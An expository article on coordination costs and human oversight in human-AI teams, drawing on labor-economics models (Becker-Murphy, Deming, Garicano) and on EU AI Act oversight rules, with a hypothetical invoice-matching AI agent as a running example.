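# Coordination work and oversight skill in human-AI teams

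## Coordination work, oversight and interface work

A human-AI team is a group in which people and AI systems depend on one another's work to reach a common goal. Researchers use the term loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026) note in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* that it is applied both to a person who controls entry to a building with the help of face recognition and to two people who fly photographic reconnaissance missions with an AI. In any such team, somebody has to divide the tasks, pass on information, settle conflicts and combine the results. This is coordination work, as distinct from the tasks themselves. Economists treat it as a cost, and it is one kind of work that people may keep as AI systems take over more of the tasks. Lawyers and psychologists use the term "human oversight" when they discuss whether those people can find and correct the AI's errors.

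*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that puts an AI agent, a system that takes actions in several steps toward a goal, in charge of accounts payable. The firm names it Heath Ledger and gives it a job description and monthly performance reviews. When an invoice arrives, the agent reads the vendor, amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or an unusual quantity. It then recommends approving, rejecting or holding the invoice. It can also send the packet to the right budget owner, ask for missing documents, and schedule the invoice for the next payment run, but a manager has to sign before the money is released.

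Extracting and matching are tasks. Routing the packet, chasing the documents and scheduling the payment are coordination work, and the agent does much of that too. If a supplier insists that the purchasing department agreed to a higher price over the phone, a person probably still has to call both sides and settle it. The manager's signature is oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, which holds the AI system, its users and the organization around them, from an oversight layer, whose members monitor that work and intervene to reduce harm. It adds that oversight usually needs several levels. The manager sees one invoice at a time, whereas a controller who reviews a whole quarter's payments might notice that the agent misreads the same supplier's credit notes every month.

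### Why dividing labor is costly

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits how far workers can specialize. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), argued that the cost of coordinating specialists more often sets the limit. In their model a team of *n* workers shares a set of tasks, all of them necessary to the product. The larger the team, the narrower each worker's share, and the better each worker becomes at it. Output per worker, *B*(*H*, *n*), therefore rises with *n*, and also with *H*, the stock of general knowledge. But a coordination cost per worker, *C*(*n*), rises with *n* as well. Specialists misunderstand one another, slack off where nobody can see what they contributed, or hold out for better terms once the others depend on them. What is left over for each worker is

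*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

and the team has reached its best size when one more specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

An invented example shows how much the best team size depends on coordination costs. Suppose *B* is 12√*n* and *C* is 2*n*. A team of four then nets 16 units per worker, a team of nine nets 18, and a team of sixteen nets 16. If coordination costs halve, so that *C* is *n*, the best size rises from nine to 36, and net output per worker doubles to 36. Lower coordination costs save time otherwise spent on meetings and misunderstandings, and they also make a much finer division of labor worthwhile. David Deming's model, which treats social skill as a worker's ability to trade tasks with others at low cost, builds on the same trade-off.

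An AI agent can raise or lower the cost term. Heath Ledger finds the right budget owner without anybody having to ask around, but it also creates a new hand-off. The office has what Hughes and Habli, borrowing from team psychology, call sequential interdependence, meaning one member must act before the next one can. Packets pile up if the manager is away, and an early wrong match passes from one step to the next until somebody stops it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, makes the related point that moving tasks from people to AI can leave people with new sub-tasks. For instance, somebody has to decide what counts as a discrepancy, or work out why the agent put an ordinary invoice on hold.

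### Four tests of meaningful oversight

Many laws call for a human in the loop, but few specify what that human should be able to do. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, which none of them defines. Even nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of the restrictions on solely automated decisions, which gives agencies a reason to hire someone to rubber-stamp them.

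Meaningful oversight, in the sense that matters for the finance office, exists when a person can find an AI's errors, understand them, and correct or stop the work, and has the time and authority to do so. Four tests bring this down to particular cases:

1. Does the overseer have independent information about the work?
2. Is the overseer competent to judge it?
3. Does the overseer have the time and the authority to intervene?
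4. Does a measured record show that the overseer catches errors?

The tests draw on Green, the European Union's AI Act, and the account of effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), but no single source sets them out in this form.

The Act covers human oversight mainly in Article 14. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*), the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and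 support. Neither article applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. An agent that matches invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so Heath Ledger's manager could use Article 14 as a benchmark but would probably have no duty to follow it.

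Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs four things to do this: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know a remedy), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that a person with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, and that oversight is effective when that person also has the fitting intentions. It follows that an employer cannot make somebody morally responsible for an AI's mistakes just by putting their name on the approval form.

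Independent information is a matter of epistemic access. A manager who reads only the agent's memo is judging the agent by its own account, and needs the invoice, the order and the delivery note to check it. Sterz and colleagues observe that the list in Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but never mentions its input, which is often the source of the problem. People who have already seen a recommendation also tend to notice whatever agrees with it, and one remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show the AI's output only after the person has formed a view of the case.

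On competence, Green points out that organizations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. The difficulty surely varies with the work. A patient clerk can establish whether an invoice agrees with the purchase order, but there is nothing comparable to check a sales forecast against until the year is over. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they regard it as a means to the other conditions. It deserves its own test because an outsider can assess it by asking about training and experience.

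An overseer can have authority on paper but not in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that seem to give a person influence but make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that everybody in the workplace routinely ignores. Overseers can just as easily have too little time. A manager with 300 packets to clear in two hours has 24 seconds for each. Rules about justification can also weaken oversight, since a manager who must file a report for every override but not for an approval always has a reason to approve.

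The empirical evidence comes mainly from Green, who argues that whoever proposes the oversight should have to prove that it works. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it, and would have to keep monitoring afterwards. Article 14 calls only for overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the machine, and does not itself require anyone to test whether they do.

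The error detection rate, the share of known errors in a piece of work that a reviewer finds, is a better measure of oversight than how often the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm. Some regulators treat frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight, but a manager who overrules the agent at random will also disagree with it often. To measure detection, the firm could slip a few faulty invoices into the manager's queue each month and count how many the manager catches. It would also have to count the sound invoices that the manager wrongly rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as intervening on errors while relying on the system where it works well. Boredom and indifference will also show up in the record as missed errors, although nobody can inspect a reviewer's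 self-control or intentions directly.

Green and Sterz and colleagues draw different conclusions from much the same literature. Green presumes that human oversight fails unless someone proves otherwise, and adds that even flawless oversight would not excuse an unjust system. Sterz and colleagues warn against discarding oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective. The four tests can support either position. If an office has generous time limits, full access to the files and well-trained staff but still misses errors, its record of catching them should count for more than those arrangements.

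### Formal and real authority

Organizational economists have studied the gap between having the last word and having control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision that comes from information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss discovers which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss decides alone. An uninformed boss does better to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation than to pick blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the boss has formal authority.

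Suppose the best project is worth *B* to the boss, and the subordinate's favorite coincides with it with probability *α*. The boss can then expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

minus the cost of looking. Raising *E* slightly brings in *B*(1 − *αe*) per unit, and this shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more closely aligned with the boss. Put an AI agent in the subordinate's place, and *αe* is roughly the share of its recommendations that are right. If half are right, checking earns half of what is at stake. At 98 in 100 it earns a fiftieth. A sensible manager will turn to other work, and the two bad invoices in every hundred will go through. With human subordinates there is some compensation, because people who expect their recommendations to count put more effort into them. It is hard to see what would play that part with Heath Ledger.

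Wiles and colleagues apply the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. They argue that the manager who signs keeps the formal authority, while real authority may pass to the AI that produced the draft. Calling the AI an "employee" may speed up this shift, a conjecture they test in an experiment with HR and finance managers.

### Interface work

Interface work is relaying, presenting or signing AI output without being able in practice to change it. This is a working label with no standing in economics or law. Some people who do this work have formal authority over the output but almost no real authority. Others, such as a clerk who reads the system's answer out over the phone, have neither. The manager with 24 seconds per packet is doing interface work, because that is too little time to review it properly. A manager who has an hour per packet and the full file but signs without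 reading is instead neglecting a review that could be done properly. In intermediate cases, a clerk who cannot change a decision may still be able to escalate it, that is, pass it to another person for a decision or a further check, which is useful if that person can act.

Interface work can be valuable in itself, and a firm may have good reason to pay for it. A supplier whose payment is on hold may be glad to reach a named person who can explain the reason plainly and notice when the supplier hasn't understood. The taxonomy that Hughes and Habli use lists human service, meaning satisfying a client through social interaction, as a separate type of task from managing others and solving problems.

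Interface work does harm when it is mistaken for a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control that arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man based on a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief, whose department had chosen to adopt it, blamed the officers who had used it. Those officers could have investigated more carefully, as Green concedes, but they had no say in whether the city used a system that the chief himself estimated to be wrong 96 percent of the time.

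Real oversight can also decay into interface work without anyone redesigning the job. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag and to follow its advice despite contrary evidence. The other is deskilling, the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. A manager who matched invoices by hand for ten years can rely on that experience for some time, but a successor who started after the agent took over has never matched one. Herrmann advises designing jobs as whole pieces of work, from preparation and planning through to execution and control, so that people are not left with only the marginal tasks.

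## Social skill as a lower cost of trading tasks

Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) treats coordination costs as a feature of individual workers, whereas Becker and Murphy treated them as a feature of an economy or an industry. Some people lose little when they trade tasks with a colleague, while others lose so much that they may as well do everything themselves. Deming's model defines social skill as whatever keeps that loss small, so charm or a liking for company counts only to the extent that it makes work easier to divide.

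### The model

Two accountants, say, have to close a company's books each month. The job consists of a great many tasks, all of them necessary, and Deming represents them as points on a line from 0 to 1. A worker's output in task *i* is

*y*(*i*) = *A* × *α*(*i*) × *l*(*i*)

Here *A* is cognitive skill, which raises output in every task by the same proportion, *α*(*i*) is the worker's particular productivity in task *i*, and *l*(*i*) is the time spent on it. Each worker has one unit of time to divide among tasks. Two workers with the same *A* can still differ considerably in their productivity at particular tasks, so they may gain from specializing.

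Deming orders the tasks so that the first worker's relative advantage is greatest at 0 and falls steadily toward 1. The ratio of the first worker's productivity to the second's is

*γ*(*i*) = (*A*₁/*A*₂) exp[*θ*(1 − 2*i*)]

The parameter *θ* measures how much the two workers' relative productivity varies across tasks. If it is zero, the ratio of their productivities is the same in every task, and they gain nothing by dividing the work. Suppose the accountants have equal cognitive skill and *θ* is 1. The first is 2.7 times as productive as the second at one end of the line (reconciling bank statements, perhaps), and the second is 2.7 times as productive as the first at the other end (getting explanations out of department heads). In the middle they are equally productive. If *θ* is 2, the factor at each end is 7.4. Deming associates a high *θ* with nonroutine work, where there is often no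 single best way to do a task.

If the accountants could trade tasks without loss, they would split the line at a single point, and each would do the tasks on one side for both of them. This is David Ricardo's theory of international trade applied to workers instead of countries, so even somebody who is better at nearly everything gains from trading. At *θ* = 1, an accountant with twice the colleague's cognitive skill would do about 61 percent of the tasks and leave the rest to the colleague.

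Some work is lost when workers trade tasks, however. Each worker has a trading factor *S* between 0 and 1, and the factor for a pair is the product *S** = *S*₁ × *S*₂. When one does work for the other, only the fraction *S** of it arrives. Trade economists call this an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. Workers lose nothing on tasks they do for themselves. Because the two factors multiply, a good coordinator can't fully make up for a bad one. For example, a worker with an *S* of 0.95 and a partner with an *S* of 0.6 have an *S** of only 0.57.

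A worker now hands over a task only if the colleague's advantage in it outweighs the melting. Writing *ω* for the first worker's wage relative to the second's, Deming obtains two thresholds:

*γ*(*i*L) = *ω*/*S**  and  *γ*(*i*H) = *S***ω*

The first worker does all the tasks below *i*L for both of them, and the second does all the tasks above *i*H. Between the thresholds, each does the tasks alone, for their own use. Dividing one condition by the other removes both *ω* and the skill ratio, and taking logarithms gives the width of this untraded zone:

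*i*H − *i*L = −ln *S**/*θ*

The zone narrows as trading gets easier and as productivity becomes more uneven. If the formula gives a number above 1, the two don't trade. When *θ* = 1, this happens if *S** is below 0.37.

When the workers have equal cognitive skill, they earn equal wages and the zone sits in the middle of the line. Deming's wage equation then implies that each earns exp[*θ*(1 − *z*)²/4] times what they would earn working alone, where *z* is the width of the zone.

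| *S** | *θ* | Thresholds | Tasks untraded | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 41% | 9% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 20% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 5% | 57% |

At *θ* = 1, a pair with an *S** of 0.9 earns about 12 percent more than a pair with an *S** of 2/3. Both partners get the higher wage even if one is a better coordinator than the other, because *S** is a property of the pair. Deming acknowledges this spillover, which makes it hard to infer a person's social skill from their pay.

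The wage is also proportional to *A*, so the same improvement in trading raises pay more for a worker with high cognitive skill, who has more to trade. This complementarity is one of the model's main predictions. The model also predicts that social skill pays best in nonroutine work, where *θ* is high. Deming treats communication as a friction that produces nothing itself, so someone who needs more meetings to reach the same output has, by definition, less social skill.

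### Evidence from jobs and wages

Deming measured the skills that occupations require using O*NET, a US Department of Labor survey of workers. His index of social skill averages four items: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Between 1980 and 2012, occupations above the median on this index grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of the US labor force, and 7.2 of those points came from jobs that also require a lot of mathematics. The share of jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social skill, including many in science and engineering, fell by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages in those jobs rose by only about 6 percent, compared with 26 percent in jobs that require both, so a shortage of engineers probably doesn't explain the decline.

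The employment trend is less robust than the wage trend. In *Appendix materials for “The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market”*, Deming (2017) compares occupations within groups of the same sex, education and industry. Occupations ten percentiles higher in social skill intensity had roughly 6 percent more employment growth over the whole period, but the difference fell to almost nothing when he controlled for other job characteristics. The difference in wage growth, about 4 to 5 percent, remained. Some of the added controls, such as how much a job involves coordinating other people, overlap heavily with social skill, so including them may remove part of what Deming was trying to detect.

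Deming used two surveys that follow young Americans into working life to test whether socially skilled people earn more, which occupational trends can't show. The NLSY79 began with people aged 14 to 22 in 1979, and the NLSY97 with people aged 12 to 16 in 1997. He compared the two cohorts at ages 25 to 33, in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the older one and from 2004 to 2012 for the younger. One standard deviation more of social skill went with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of full-time work in the older cohort and a 3.0 point higher chance in the younger. Among full-time workers, the wage return to one standard deviation of social skill rose from 2.0 to 3.7 percent, while the return to cognitive skill fell from 20.3 to 15.1 percent.

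The employment result is more certain than the wage result. The 1.7-point rise in the wage return has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the true rise could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Even in the younger cohort, social skill paid about a quarter as much as cognitive skill.

The surveys may also be poor measures of social skill. The comparison between cohorts relies on two answers about sociability in the NLSY79 and two questionnaire items on extroversion in the NLSY97. Deming and Silliman (2025), in *Skills and human capital in the labor market*, describe an experiment by Ben Weidmann and Deming that casts doubt on such measures. Weidmann and Deming randomly assigned people to several teams in turn and estimated how much each person raised their team's performance. Some people consistently improved their teams, and they scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs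 of eyes. But the effect was not associated with IQ, conscientiousness or extraversion. Deming points out that a poor proxy for social skill will tend to understate its return. That is right if the proxy is merely noisy. But if outgoing people do well for other reasons, such as interviewing well, the estimates partly reflect those advantages rather than social skill.

The evidence on complementarity is mixed. In the NLSY79, using a wider age range and a fuller measure that includes high school clubs and sports, one more standard deviation of social skill was worth $1.20 an hour to a worker of average cognitive skill and $2.25 to a worker one standard deviation above average. Deming found no such pattern for other "noncognitive" traits such as self-esteem, which is evidence against the idea that all the tests measure one underlying ability. In the appendix, the pattern is strong among men,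 white workers and people with some college education. Among women it appears in dollars, which is all the model requires, but not in percentage terms. Among nonwhite workers and those without college, Deming found no significant complementarity on either scale. The pattern is also missing from the comparison between the two cohorts, perhaps because that comparison uses a narrower age range and a less complete measure of social skill.

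Workers who changed jobs give a further test. The model predicts that people should earn more when they move into nonroutine work, but in the NLSY79 they earned more when they moved into routine work. Moves into socially demanding jobs fit the model better. A job ten percentiles higher on the social skill index paid about 0.4 percent more to a worker of average social skill and 0.9 percent more to one a standard deviation above. (Deming's text gives 3.9 and 8.9 percent, ten times what his table of estimates implies.)

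### Later estimates

Studies from other countries have mostly found the same trend. According to Deming and Silliman, the wage return to noncognitive skill nearly doubled in Sweden between 1992 and 2013, and in Finland it rose by about 30 percent between 2001 and 2015 while the return to cognitive skill fell by 35 percent. Noncognitive skill is a broad category, and the Swedish measure, which comes from interviews with military recruits, includes traits such as emotional stability and persistence. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) separates the traits for half a million Finnish men and finds that extraversion accounts for the rise, while the return to conscientiousness stayed flat. The gains were largest for lower earners and for men on the margin of employment. This fits badly with a model in which social skill is worth most to the workers with the most valuable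 tasks to trade. Extraversion may help people find jobs more than it helps them share tasks with coworkers.

The newest estimate comes from Germany. Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, compares people born from 1987 to 1995 with people born from 1996 to 2003, using skills measured at age 17 and wages at the start of their careers. He argues that the usual method of holding education constant is wrong for estimating a skill's total value, because skills at 17 also affect who goes to university. He therefore separates the direct return, with later education held fixed, from the total return. He also allows for unobserved ability that influences schooling, measured skills and wages.

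The direct return to one standard deviation of social skill rose by 6.5 percentage points between the German cohorts. The total return to diligence, which covers effort at school and persistence, fell by about 5 points overall and by about 10 among people with low cognitive skill, who had often gone into routine work. Navarini built his skill measures from more than 150 items on a common scale, which avoids much of the mismatch between the two American surveys. His study is therefore better evidence than Deming's that the return to social skill has changed over time, though only for young workers in one country.

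These findings all concern labor markets before generative AI was widespread. The Swedish data end in 2013 and the Finnish data in 2015, and the youngest people in the German data were about 19 when ChatGPT came out.

### What changes when AI enters

Deming explained the trend by arguing that computers were bad at human interaction, so automation raised the value of people who were good at it. That was a reasonable premise in 2017, but language models can now hold conversations, write fluent messages and pass information between colleagues. His article doesn't consider machines that take part in trading tasks, but his equations have implications for that case.

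AI could make trading tasks easier for everyone. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes matching algorithms that take a list of tasks, a list of workers with their skills, and any constraints, and compute the most valuable assignment. An AI system may supply the skill estimates. This would partly substitute for *S*, which Deming suggests reading as the probability that a worker correctly communicates what they are good at. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) says that AI can also change how hard it is to move context from one worker to another. For instance, a good automatic summary of a half-finished job would save the next person an hour of questions.

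If such tools halved the loss from trading tasks for both pairs in the earlier comparison, their trading factors would rise from 0.9 to 0.95 and from 2/3 to 0.83, and the better pair's wage advantage would fall from 12 to 6 percent. Everyone would earn more, but social skill would make less difference to wages. This result depends on the tools helping poor coordinators most. If they instead raised both factors by 10 percent, to 0.99 and 0.73, the advantage would grow slightly, to 13 percent, because a pair that already trades most of its tasks benefits more from each improvement. In the long run, the advantage is more likely to narrow, because *S** cannot exceed 1 and good coordinators have little room to improve.

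AI could also make productivity more uneven, which would raise the return to social skill. If *θ* goes from 1 to 2, the better pair's advantage rises from 12 to 14 percent. Measured against what each person would earn alone, it rises from 13 percentage points to 19. But *θ* depends on how workers differ from one another. An AI tool that doubles both accountants' speed at bank reconciliations leaves their relative productivity, and so *θ*, unchanged. To raise *θ*, the tool would have to help different people with different tasks, as it might if only one accountant learned to build forecasts with it. If it mainly helped people with whatever they are worst at, *θ* would fall, and at *θ* = 0.5 the better pair's advantage is only about 8 percent.

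If AI does most of the tasks itself, people have less to trade. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the tasks, spread evenly along the line, and does them equally well for every pair. The better pair's advantage then drops from 12 percent to about 2 percent. The size of the drop also depends on which tasks AI does. The advantage falls to 9 percent if AI does only the 41 percent of tasks in the middle, which the weaker pair never traded, and to 7 percent if it does the same number of tasks spread evenly.

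*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models both people and AI as having two separate capabilities, competence at tasks and coordination. Coordination determines how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows. The paper's worked example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at coding and writing, and would earn 0.70 working alone. In a firm, they raise everyone else's output and earn 2.41, while the specialists earn 4.15.

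Imas and colleagues then add AI agents that any firm can copy at a fixed cost. If the AI beats every human at both tasks but coordinates only about as well as the average person, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 versus 0.39), because the AI can do so much once somebody organizes it. If the AI has only modest task skills but coordinates so well that larger firms are always more productive, all the specialists keep their jobs and some coordinators lose theirs. If the AI is strong at both the tasks and coordination, the coordinators are unemployed, while specialists still find work in a small market.

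Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. They describe current AI as still fairly poor at coordinating, which would put the present closer to the case that favors human coordinators. Even in that case, the coordinators' advantage is only relative, since their wage of 0.48 is a fifth of what they earned before the AI arrived.

### Traded work needs no checking

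In Deming's model, part of what workers trade is lost, but they know in advance how much will arrive, and what arrives has no errors. Workers spend all their time producing tasks and none checking what colleagues send them. An AI agent that matches invoices, delivers its memo at once and never misunderstands a request would have a trading factor close to 1. A manager who followed the model would give the agent every task at which it is relatively better, without accounting for the two bad invoices in every hundred.

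A small extension shows what is missing. Say that errors spoil a share *q* of the value of traded work, and that the person who receives it finds and repairs a share *d* of the damage at no cost. The effective trading factor becomes

*S** × [1 − *q*(1 − *d*)]

If *S** is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the effective factor is 0.88 for a recipient who catches nine in ten errors and 0.72 for one who catches none. At *θ* = 1, the first recipient should leave about 13 percent of tasks untraded and the second about 33 percent. The second will do this only if they know they are missing errors. If they assume the work is sound, they will keep trading as though the factor were 0.9, and the hand-offs will seem smooth to them.

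Deming and Silliman let *S* cover both discovering what colleagues are good at and coordinating with them. If it also covered checking, it would no longer be a trait that a worker carries from task to task, because finding errors depends on knowing the subject. In the model, people also give away the tasks at which they are relatively worst. At *θ* = 1, the accountant at the far end of the line buys work from somebody 2.7 times as productive at it. The gain from trade is largest there, but the buyer is probably also least able to tell whether the work is right. When trading is easier, people trade more tasks, so they may end up receiving more work that they can't judge.

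Deming's data also separate social skill from skill at finding errors. To measure how routine a job is, he uses an O*NET question about repetitive work that gives checking entries in a ledger as its example of a mental activity. Auditing and verifying fall under a different measure, the use of information, which he includes only as a control. His measure of social skill includes neither. A rising return to social skill is therefore no reason to expect the workers who earn it to be good at finding errors.

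Deming and Silliman's separate model of decision-making skill is closer to oversight. A worker chooses between a method with a known result and one whose result depends on circumstances, and can first learn more about those circumstances at a cost. Decision-making skill is the inverse of that cost. Workers with a very high cost choose the same method every time. A reviewer deciding whether to accept an AI's draft or redo the work by a trusted method faces much the same choice, and one with low decision-making skill would accept every draft or none. The skill predicts income in the United States and Denmark even after controlling for education and IQ, but assessing it does not replace measuring a reviewer's error detection rate.

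## How many managers are needed when AI makes coordination cheaper

In Deming's model, workers trade tasks as equals. In most firms, however, managers do much of the coordination, and if AI makes this work easier, each manager may be able to supervise more people. The number of workers or AI agents that one manager supervises is called the span of control. A firm with wider spans needs fewer managers and fewer layers between its most junior staff and its chief executive, but each remaining manager has less time to oversee each subordinate.

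### Passing problems up

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains management as a way of economizing on knowledge. Workers handle common problems and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, so experts avoid routine work and workers don't have to learn to handle rare cases.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a simple version of the model. Each worker faces a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, and solves it if the worker's knowledge, *z*, exceeds the difficulty. So *z* is also the share of problems that the worker can solve alone. Each request for help takes up a fraction *h* of the time of a "solver", whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver with *n* workers is fully occupied when

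*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1

Suppose workers can solve half their problems and each request takes a quarter of the solver's time. The solver can then support eight workers. If the solver can solve 90 percent of problems, the team completes 7.2 of its eight problems, whereas the same nine people working alone would complete 4.9 of nine. Either halving the time per request or teaching the workers to solve three-quarters of their problems would double the number of workers the solver can support to 16.

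AI could work through either route. A tool that summarizes the case before the manager sees it lowers *h*, and one that answers the worker's question raises *z*, as when an AI assistant reduces escalations in a call center. The two routes shift decisions in opposite directions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found in 2014 that information technology moved decisions down to workers, while communication technology moved them up to headquarters. Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg showed in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2006) that easier communication widens managers' spans of control and can raise inequality by concentrating earnings at the top, because the best managers can apply their knowledge to more people's problems.

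Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, on the manager's role in this arrangement: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." This arrangement relies on workers recognizing exceptions. In the model, a failed attempt produces nothing, so failure is obvious. But a real worker who believes a wrong answer is right has no reason to ask for help, so the manager never hears about the mistake.

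### AI as worker and as solver

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. An agent can work alone, work under a human solver, or act as a solver for human workers. The time a solver spends on each request for help stays the same, so any change in spans comes from a change in who supervises whom.

"Basic" AI has as much knowledge as a worker did before AI. It takes over routine work and draws the most knowledgeable workers into problem-solving. The best human solvers move to supporting AI agents, and the remaining workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable solvers than before. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banks, where AI has taken over tasks that used to bring junior analysts into contact with senior partners. "Advanced" AI has as much knowledge as a solver did before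 AI. It answers the questions of the least knowledgeable workers and pushes the least knowledgeable solvers back into routine work.

The effect on spans depends on how often the agents need help. In the paper's illustrations, *h* is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. With these values, its equations give spans from 2 to about 8.5 before AI, and the best solvers have the largest teams because they supervise the best workers. If these solvers switch to basic agents that can solve 42.5 percent of problems, their span falls to about 3.5. With advanced agents that can solve 85 percent, it rises to about 13.

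Ide and Talamàs also compare autonomous AI with AI that can only advise people. Advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable most, but the economy produces less with it. This lost output is only a partial argument against rules that keep a person in charge of every action, because the agents in the model never give a wrong answer that looks right. The comparison therefore leaves out the main benefit of such rules, which is that a person can catch those errors.

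The model also assumes that knowledge is nested, meaning a solver can do everything that a less knowledgeable worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets AI be better than a person in one dimension and worse in another. A hierarchy can then also be used to screen work and to combine human and AI knowledge to solve problems that neither could solve alone. This implies that a human supervisor may be unable to judge part of what an AI agent produces, which nested knowledge rules out.

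*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds AI errors to Garicano's framework. In this model, AI sometimes gives confident wrong answers, and people can check its output only within their own area of knowledge. Checking and correcting the output takes workers' or experts' time. The paper considers both AI that automates tasks and AI that assists people, each at the worker and expert levels. In all four cases, the number of workers per expert first falls as AI improves, then rises.

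The reason for the early fall depends on the arrangement. When AI automates the workers' tasks, the firm needs fewer workers but nearly as many experts, because difficult cases keep coming. In the other arrangements, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers, who escalate more cases. Xu and colleagues therefore warn firms not to remove management layers in anticipation of better AI, since the shortage of experts is likely to be worst during the transition.

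### A floor under the cost of supervision

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, works directly with the share of a manager's time that each worker takes up. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, let AI reduce this share toward zero. The September version adds a decision floor, the supervisory time per worker that AI cannot remove because some consequential decisions still need a person. With identical managers, the cost per worker is

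*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the manager time each worker requires without AI, *K* is the firm's stock of AI that helps with coordination, *γ* is how effectively that AI reduces routine supervision, and *f* is the minimum time each worker requires. AI reduces only the part of this time above *f*. A manager has one unit of time, so the largest possible team is 1/*c*.

Suppose a manager with a 40-hour week spends five hours on each worker, so *c*₀ is 0.125 and the largest team is eight. Decisions that AI cannot take over fill 48 minutes of those five hours, so *f* is 0.02. The rest is scheduling, status reports, reminders and other routine coordination. The table shows what happens as AI improves. Its manager counts include managers of other managers and use Farach's approximation that *N* workers need *N*/(*S* − 1) managers when the span is *S*.

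| *γK* | Largest team with the floor | Largest team without it | Managers per 10,000 workers with the floor | Managers per 10,000 workers without it | Share of a manager's time spent on floor decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1,429 | 1,429 | 16% |
| 4 | 24 | 40 | 428 | 256 | 49% |
| 99 | 48 | 800 | 215 | 13 | 95% |
| No limit | 50 | No limit | 204 | 0 | 100% |

At *γK* = 4, AI has removed four-fifths of the routine coordination and the span has tripled. Between 4 and 99, the remaining routine time falls by another factor of 20, but the span only doubles because the floor makes up most of the time that is left. The last column describes a manager with a full team, whose job changes from mostly routine coordination to almost entirely consequential decisions about 48 people.

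A manager can handle a span of at most 1/*c*, but a firm may want smaller teams. In Farach's production function, a team of *n* equally skilled workers supplies the effective labor of *n*/(1 + *cn*) workers, so a team at its maximum size loses half its labor to coordination. At *γK* = 4, one manager with 24 workers gets the equivalent of about 12, while three managers with eight workers each would get the equivalent of 18. A firm could therefore use better AI to reduce coordination losses in its existing teams. Whether it should cut managers instead depends on what they cost.

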